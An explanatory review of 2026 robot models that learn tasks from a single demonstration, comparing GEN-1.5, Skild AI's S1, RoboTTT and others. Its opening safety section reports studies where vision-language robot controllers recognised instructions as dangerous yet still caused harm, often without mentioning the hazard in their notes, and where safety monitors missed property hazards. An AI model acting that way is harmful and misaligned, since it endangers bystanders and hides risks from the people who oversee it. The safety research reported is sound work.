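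Chang and colleagues also tested twelve general-purpose vision-language models that controlled the robot by choosing from a set of movements. When asked whether instructions were risky, ten of the models judged more than 87% of the hazardous ones to be so. When they controlled the robot, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused more than 70% of the time. GPT-6 Astra judged 89.0% of the instructions risky but still caused harm in 39.2% of attempts. In about half of all harmful attempts, the notes the models wrote as they acted never mentioned the victim or the hazard. A model's answers to safety questions are therefore a poor guide to its behaviour as a robot controller.

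### Ways to limit what a robot does

The most direct remedy is to include demonstrations of the robot not carrying out unsafe instructions. Chen and colleagues generated recordings in which the robot receives an unsafe instruction, approaches the objects and then returns to its starting position. They mixed these with an equal number of safe demonstrations. On the real arm, completed unsafe tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%.

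This is a large effect, but the refusal recordings came from the same set of scenarios as the tests, so it is weak evidence of how the model would handle hazards nobody anticipated. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs of scenarios where the safe and unsafe versions looked or sounded alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. Chen and colleagues suspect the model learned to recognise surface features of the dangerous scenes.

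For the sorted blocks, the equivalent would be a few recordings in which a person places one block and leaves the others. This is practical with five minutes of data, but a physical prompt has room for very little. Generalist has also described no way to mark a clip as an example of what to avoid, so a robot given a clip of someone sorting blocks as a warning would probably sort them.

Another option is a separate model that monitors the robot and can stop it. Chen and colleagues tried this with a vision-language model, which flagged 77% of unsafe scenarios on average and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones. It detected every electrical and fire hazard but none of the property hazards, such as throwing away a wallet or a ring. Moving a user's paper or rearranging their things is closest to the property hazards, so a monitor like this might well miss it.

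Google DeepMind puts a reasoning model in charge of the policy. Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, plans a task and passes the movements to a VLA. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether such a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

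This approach includes written rules, which models have had trouble following. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave leading models of September 2025 a physical limit, such as a maximum weight for each arm, and asked them to point to objects the robot could handle in a picture. The models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 follows safety instructions significantly better than its predecessor.

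Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that stopping when people enter the work area is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A workplace would still need conventional protection, such as a fence or a certified emergency stop. Neither would keep a robot from taking unwanted actions, such as sorting blocks that someone wanted left alone.

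## Other robot models of 2026 that learn from one demonstration

Several groups besides Generalist published robot systems in 2026 that learn a new task from one demonstration, some of them months before GEN-1.5. The systems differ mainly in what the demonstration contains and whether the developers trained the model to use it. Most developers did, so GEN-1.5 is unusual in not having been trained to do this.

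### Predicting the video before the movement

Rhoda AI presented its model and announced $450 million in funding in March 2026, according to The Robot Report's *Rhoda AI exits stealth with $450M to train robots from video* (2026). The company calls it a Direct Video-Action Model. Rhoda AI's *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* (2026) explains that the model treats control as video generation. The network predicts what the camera should show next if the task goes well, and the system produces movements to match.

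A video model can pretrain on recordings without robot actions, which are far more plentiful than recordings with them. According to *Ep#79* of the RoboPapers podcast, which discusses the work, Rhoda can train its base model on hundreds of years of video. Generalist's half a million hours of data come to about 57 years. Rhoda's model then needs as little as 20 hours of data to learn a complex task with several steps. It can also learn a task from a video of a person doing it, which Paxton counts among the year's most exciting robotics results.

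Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-WAM*, describe a model of the same general kind in more detail. Most of them work at Robbyant, the robotics team of the Chinese company Ant Group. Their model splits each prediction into two parts:

p(x, a | past, c) = p(x | past, c) × p(a | x, past, c)

Here x is the next short stretch of robot video, a is the matching stretch of actions, and c is the task, given as a human video or an instruction. The first factor predicts what should happen next, and the second finds the actions that would make it happen. A human video contains no robot actions, but it shows how the scene should change, which the first factor has to predict.

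Training such a model requires pairs of human and robot recordings of the same task, which are scarce. Zhou and colleagues therefore started with robot recordings and used image and video generators to make clips of human hands doing the same tasks, often in other rooms and with other objects. This gave them 74,200 pairs covering about 8,600 tasks, compared with 344 tasks in the most varied hand-collected dataset in their comparison.

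Zhou and colleagues also had to keep the model from ignoring the human video, a problem Fu and colleagues had with DROID. Zhou's team made the model predict several later stretches of video as well, because those are harder to guess from the robot's recent camera images.

The model succeeded 47.0% of the time on seven simulated tasks held out of its training. LingBot-VA, the strongest comparison model that predicts both video and actions, succeeded about 17.5% of the time. The seven tasks come from the same benchmark as 43 tasks used in training, so the model had already trained in that simulator.

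### When a demonstration helps and when words work better

Behavior Prompting Policy, from June 2026, uses a prompt much closer to GEN-1.5's. In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) give the model one recording with images, proprioception and actions. A person can make this recording with a handheld gripper built around an iPhone. The model trains on sets of recordings, with each set covering one task, much as Duan and colleagues' network did.

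The study is most useful for its controlled comparisons. Its main finding, discussed earlier with GEN-1.5's pretraining, is that the variety of training tasks matters more than the number of demonstrations of each. Patel and colleagues also tested what a demonstration adds to other ways of specifying a task. On 50 new drawings, the model's error was 80.7% lower than that of a similar model given only a picture of the finished drawing, which shows the result but not the order or direction of the strokes.

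On simulated tasks that chain two actions, such as opening a drawer and then putting something away, the model did 10.7% better than a version that received written instructions. The researchers then removed some training examples, so that the model had never practised the second action in a scene where the first was already complete. The advantage grew to 20.8%, so the demonstration helped more when the test was further from the training data.

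The result reversed when training had little variety. Patel and colleagues trained both versions on three ways to fold a sweater. The version with written instructions made the right fold in 74 of 75 attempts, and the version with demonstrations did so in 59. In 12 of the demonstration version's 16 failures, the robot carried out all or part of a different fold, so the main problem was identifying the task. A written instruction only has to identify one of three known folds, whereas a recording also contains the sweater's position and the demonstrator's speed, which the model can mistake for part of the task.

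The researchers also measured which part of the recording most influenced the network at each moment. As the robot drew, the network's attention moved along the demonstration in step with the drawing. When the researchers erased part of the drawing during an attempt, attention jumped back to the matching earlier moment and then moved forward again. Huang and colleagues describe this kind of lookup in general terms, but whether GEN-1.5 works this way is unknown.

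The erasure test also suggests a possible weakness in GEN-1.5. Behavior Prompting Policy keeps only a short record of its own attempt, and its error rose by about 5.5 pixels after the erasure. The error of Fu and colleagues' In-Context Robot Transformer, which keeps the whole attempt, rose by about 10.5 pixels. A drawing that returns to an earlier state contradicts the record in the transformer's context and looks unlike anything in the model's training. GEN-1.5 keeps up to 27 seconds of its own attempt, so it might also perform worse if a person undid the robot's work. But its pretraining recordings are much more varied and probably include many people starting again after something went wrong.

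### A memory of several minutes

*RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, July 2026) extended the context of NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1.7, which normally acts on the current moment alone, to 8,000 timesteps, or more than four minutes. Most of the team works at NVIDIA, and Jim Fan was one of the project's senior advisers.

Storing every past moment for attention takes more computation as the record grows. Jiang and colleagues instead added small networks whose weights change while the robot is working. They call these fast weights, W, and update them at every timestep t:

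W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇‖f_W(K_t) − V_t‖²

K_t and V_t are two encodings of the current moment. The gradient step trains the small network f to produce V_t from K_t. To retrieve a memory, the model feeds another encoding, Q_t, into f and uses the output.

A network with one weight shows how this stores a moment. Suppose f multiplies its input by W, which starts at 0, and the moment to remember has K = 1 and V = 3. With η = 0.25, the gradient is 2 × (0 − 3) × 1 = −6, so W becomes 1.5. If a similar moment comes again, the gradient is −3 and W becomes 2.25. An input of 1 now returns 2.25, which is close to 3. The memory stays the same size, but later moments can overwrite earlier ones.

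RoboTTT falls between changing the weights and placing a demonstration in context. It updates its fast weights with gradient steps during the attempt, but they start from the same values in every rollout, and its other weights stay fixed. For the user, it works like a context window, since nobody has to run any training.

In a test of learning from one demonstration, a person assembled a toy circuit by hand in front of the robot, and someone then reset the parts. The robot assembled the circuit correctly in 6 of 10 trials, while a version with a simpler kind of memory never succeeded. The written instruction was always "assemble circuit", so only the video showed which parts to use and in what order. The task is therefore a better test of whether the robot uses the demonstration than a task like opening a jar.

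This test is a weaker one of learning something new, because the robot had already trained on about six hours of circuit assembly covering 20 arrangements. The test used other arrangements, so the video only had to convey a new combination of movements the robot had practised.

The longer memory also helped without any demonstration. Jiang and colleagues pretrained versions with different context lengths and tested them on three assembly jobs that take one to five minutes. The average progress score rose from 43.9% with 1,000 timesteps of context, about as long as GEN-1.5's 30-second window, to 71.5% with 8,000. The models with less memory often confused stages that looked alike. GEN-1.5 would probably have similar trouble with jobs of this length, although its architecture and training are different.

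RoboTTT can also learn from its own mistakes within an attempt, though it needed special training to do so. The researchers recorded robot attempts in which a person took over after each error. In training, the model kept the errors in its memory but learned to imitate only the corrections. This raised its score on a toy-car assembly task by 36%. Training on the corrections alone raised the scores of the two models with longer memory by an average of 13%.

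### Skild AI's S1

Skild AI released S1 on 25 August 2026, about a week after GEN-1.5. In both training and use, S1 receives its task only as a demonstration, usually a video of a person, with no written instruction. The room, camera angle or body in the demonstration can differ from the robot's own, so the model has to infer the demonstrator's goal and its own progress towards it.

Like Patel and colleagues, Skild AI attributes the ability to variety in the training data. If the data includes many tasks for similar scenes, the model can't infer the task from the scene and has to use the demonstration. The company combines data from teleoperation, handheld grippers, first-person video and simulation because it thinks no single source is cheap, varied and close to the robot. GEN-1.5's pretraining, by contrast, included no simulation.

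S1 potted a plant, cooked a pancake, made pour-over coffee and assembled a kit, in attempts that took up to ten minutes and dozens of steps. Skild AI reports that none of the four tasks was in the training data. Some of the movements were also new to the model, including digging a hole in soil and flipping the pancake.

Skild AI published a timeline for the plant. The materials arrived at its office at 8:54 p.m., and the team spent 22 minutes setting up the scene. They started recording one first-person demonstration at 9:16 and finished by 9:22. The robot began the task at 9:27. A GEN-1.5 user can start the robot faster, but a demonstration of several minutes would not fit in GEN-1.5's window. Skild AI has not yet explained how S1 stores a demonstration that long.

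S1 also departs from its demonstrations, as GEN-1.5 does. When the recording showed a watering can but the robot had only a cup of water, it used the cup. When a glass was already nearly full of juice, the robot only topped it up. In one recording the demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, and the robot did that step more carefully. These choices are sensible, but as with GEN-1.5's sorted blocks, a user who wanted an exact copy would have no obvious way to ask for one.

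### Demonstrations against instructions, from 1,000 to 100,000 hours

Skild AI's best evidence is a controlled comparison between a model prompted with demonstrations and one prompted with written instructions, using between 1,000 and 100,000 hours of training data. At each size, the two models had the same data, computing power and architecture, except for the part that encodes the prompt.

| Tasks | Training data | With a demonstration | With written instructions |
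|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 1,000 hours | 43% | 53% |
| Not in the training data | 100,000 hours | 66% | 9% |

The result for 1,000 hours agrees with Patel and colleagues' sweater test. With little data, a video contains more detail than the model can learn to interpret, and a short instruction is enough to identify a familiar task. Demonstrations overtook instructions on these tasks as the data grew. Skild AI says this is because an instruction can allow many ways to do a task, while a demonstration shows one.

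The gap on unseen tasks is too large to be a minor effect of the prompt's format. Both models had learned from the same recordings, so the model with instructions should have had similar basic skills. It apparently could not connect the words to movements it had never made, or to an unfamiliar sequence of steps. Skild AI doesn't give the wording of the instructions, though, and a model with detailed ones might have done considerably better than 9%. An instruction like "Pot the plant" would leave the robot to plan the whole job, whereas a separate instruction for each step would supply the sequence.

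The company also measured how far a scene can differ from the demonstration. S1 still worked well when objects were moved by up to 30 cm and turned by up to 45 degrees, and when they were swapped for others with the same function. Its success fell substantially only when the layout forced the robot to do half the actions with the other arm. Generalist has published no comparable measurements for GEN-1.5.

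### One prompt and 380 demonstrations

Skild AI also fine-tuned the model that takes written instructions on the unseen tasks, using between 1 and 2,000 teleoperated demonstrations. By interpolating between its measurements, the company estimated that this model needed about 380 demonstrations to match the 66% that the other model achieved with one demonstration in context. With 2,000, it reached 86%.

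This figure compares two particular models, and it would be lower if the fine-tuned model adapted faster. GEN-1.5 reached 83% with only about 50 demonstrations per task, although its tasks were much shorter. The comparison also leaves out fine-tuning S1 itself, which a user might prefer. If fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations raised S1 well above 66%, prompting would be a good start but would not replace training.

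The 86% also shows that learning from a single demonstration still has a drawback. More data would be worth collecting for a task the robot repeats all year, but nobody could record 2,000 demonstrations of a new task every day.

### Why 66% and 59% cannot be ranked

S1's 66% is an average over steps, with people intervening after failures, while GEN-1.5's 59% is an average over whole tasks. Without human help, a robot that failed at the second of 30 steps could not be tested on the other 28.

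This kind of score can be high even if the robot never finishes the task. For example, if making a pancake takes ten steps and the robot always succeeds at every step except the flip, it scores 90%, even though a person has to do the flip every time.

If a robot had a 66% chance of completing each step without help, independently of the others, it would complete three steps in a row 29% of the time and ten steps less than 2% of the time. S1's rate for whole tasks is probably higher, because its failures are likely to cluster in the harder tasks. Skild AI doesn't publish that rate or the number of tasks or attempts behind the average.

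Converting GEN-1.5's figure into a score per step would be just as speculative. A robot that grips a jar, loosens the lid and then drops it has done most of the steps but has presumably failed the task. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the published numbers would not be comparable even if the scoring rules were identical.

| | GEN-1.5 | S1 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | Recording with sensor data and actions | Video of a person |
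| Training | Continuous recordings, with no separate demonstrations | A demonstration in every episode |
| Length of tasks | Seconds | Up to ten minutes |
| Main result | 59% of attempts at ten short tasks | 66% of steps in unseen tasks, with human help after failures |
| Best comparison | Ten gradient steps on about 50 demonstrations | The same data and architecture with written instructions |

S1's results are better evidence that a demonstration determines what the robot does, because the comparison model did so badly without one. They also cover longer, more complicated tasks. GEN-1.5's results are more informative about where the ability to learn from one demonstration comes from, since S1's developers trained it for that purpose. A direct comparison would need both models to attempt the same tasks on similar robots, with completed tasks and completed steps counted separately.

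### General-purpose models as robot learners

In the autumn, several groups tried to get the same ability from models not trained to control robots. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, from September, tested GPT-6 Astra on real robots. Given one video of a person, the system picked up a towel and a notebook in two of three attempts each. It never picked up either without the video.

The difference is probably real, even though each condition had only six attempts. If the video had no effect, the chance that all four successes would be among the six attempts with a video would be only about 3%. The system also unscrewed a bottle cap in none of three attempts without a demonstration, two of three with a robot video, and all three when the recorded actions were added. This is consistent with Patel and colleagues' finding that removing actions from the prompt made fine movements worse.

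Speed is a bigger problem. With the video, GPT-6 Astra's attempts to pick up the towel took 19 minutes on average and involved about 77 decisions each. GEN-1.5 outputs 77 actions in less than a second, although each action covers a much smaller movement.

A method from October by Bao and colleagues lets a model look up parts of a demonstration as needed. Before acting, the model receives a few key images and a written outline of the stages. When it is about to grasp something, or after a grasp has failed, it loads a short clip of that moment in the demonstration. Bao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra direct a version of π0.5, which handled the difficult contact with objects.

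This selective viewing raised success on a set of long simulated tasks by up to 12 percentage points, while showing the model the whole video or a fixed set of images raised it by at most 2. On 120 difficult variations of the simulated tasks, successes rose from 104 to 115. GEN-1.5's window fits only a few seconds of demonstration, so a similar lookup could help it with longer tasks, but another program would have to choose the clips.

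### A spreadsheet model that controls a robot

In November, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026) reported results with TabICLv2, a model trained to fill in tables of numbers, in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners*. TabICLv2 receives rows of examples and predicts the missing value in a new row. Its pretraining included no robot data.

They turned a demonstration into a table in which each row is one moment. The input columns contain a compressed description of the camera images and the robot's position, and the output columns contain the next eight actions in compressed form. While the robot works, its current situation becomes a new row with the outputs missing. The model fills them in, the robot carries out the eight actions, and the process repeats.

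With one demonstration, the system succeeded 62.7% of the time on held-out tasks from LIBERO and 49.3% on five held-out kinds of task from Meta-World, another simulated benchmark. The best alternatives reached 41.8% and 43.5%. On LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded 26.7% of the time without a demonstration and 41.7% after fine-tuning on one. The LIBERO results are close to a comparison missing for GEN-1.5, between prompting and fine-tuning with the same single demonstration. Prompting had the higher success rate here, but the two methods used different models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

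Xu and colleagues also ran the control that GEN-1.5's test lacks. When they kept the starting scene the same and changed only the demonstration, the robot achieved the demonstrated goal in 75.6% of attempts. With five demonstrations in context instead of one, average success on LIBERO rose to 81.3%, again with no change to the weights.

Robot pretraining may still be necessary despite these results. A much simpler method achieved the 41.8% on LIBERO by finding the most similar moment in the demonstration and copying its action, so a robot can do a good part of this benchmark by staying close to the demonstrated motion. Handling jars and zips on a real table is likely to require more. The results show that a respectable one-shot success rate is weak evidence of broad physical knowledge unless simple methods do poorly on the same test.

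*Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026), another project from the autumn, adds to the demonstration the forces between the robot and an object, and how they change over time. Two people can wipe a plate with the same motion but press with very different force, and a camera may show little of the difference.

### Dream-1 and unfamiliar robots

In October 2026, the new company Dream Labs released Dream-1, which is designed to work on a robot it has never controlled. According to Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), a user can connect almost any two-armed robot with simple grippers and have it start on a task without demonstrations or fine-tuning. The company tested Dream-1 on 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation and on several real ones, including the PR2, a research robot from 18 years ago.

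Like Zhou and colleagues' model, Dream-1 is a world action model, which predicts both what will happen and what the robot should do. In February, its developers found that an earlier model could do unfamiliar tasks on a new robot after training on only 30 minutes of that robot's data. For many robots, Dream-1 doesn't need even this training. Dream Labs also reports one-shot embodiment learning, in which the model learns to use a new robot body, rather than do a new task, from a single example.

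Dream Labs published up to five selected rollouts for each simulated robot. They show that Dream-1 can control the robots, but not how reliably. Outsiders can test this through the model's public API, which starts at $3 an hour. Generalist offered no such access to GEN-1.5 at its release.

### How well the GPT-3 comparison holds up

Generalist compares GEN-1.5 with GPT-3. According to 华尔街见闻, Ted Xiao, who worked on Gemini Robotics at Google DeepMind, said the sudden jump in ability was like using GPT-3 for the first time. He also called learning a task from one demonstration a "holy grail" of robotics and GEN-1.5 the best result so far. Jim Fan was cautiously optimistic.

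Skild AI similarly says robotics has been stuck in the era of BERT, an earlier language model that needed fine-tuning for each use. It says the main purpose of pretraining is to make learning from a prompt possible. Paxton writes of a "GPT moment", based on the work of Generalist, Skild AI, Rhoda and Robbyant.

GEN-1.5 most resembles GPT-3 in how it came to learn from examples. GPT-3 learned to predict the next word and GEN-1.5 the next action, and both turned out to be able to use examples in their context. S1 resembles GPT-3 less in this respect because Skild AI trained it on demonstrations from the start.

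A modest success rate doesn't rule out a major advance either. GPT-3 was a major advance with averages of about 45% and 65%, which Generalist cites. Their similarity to GEN-1.5's 59% and 83% means little, because answering a question and opening a jar have no common scale of difficulty.

GPT-3 improved with more examples in its prompt. GEN-1.5 has not yet matched this, and its context window has room for only a few demonstrations. Xu and colleagues' system comes closer, since its success rate rose with extra demonstrations while its weights stayed fixed, but only in simulation.

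The larger gap is in the range of tasks tested. GPT-3's averages cover a broad suite of language tasks, while GEN-1.5's cover ten short tasks at a table. GPT-3 was important partly because the same method worked on so many different problems, and ten tasks aren't enough to show that for a robot. S1 adds much longer jobs, but Skild AI doesn't list the tasks behind its averages.

A wider test would be slow but feasible. One robot would need about 67 hours to attempt 100 tasks 20 times each, at two minutes per attempt including the reset, and several robots could finish in a few days. If people outside the company chose the tasks, the result would be much better evidence for the comparison than a higher success rate on the original ten.

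Paxton's standard for a GPT moment is more practical. It is essentially that someone without a background in robotics can use a robot to solve their own problems. Recording one demonstration is simple enough for that, and S1's 11 minutes from the start of recording to the robot's first attempt would be acceptable for many jobs. But neither Generalist nor Skild AI has reported how often the robot succeeds when a customer teaches it an unfamiliar task at a cluttered table with no engineer present.
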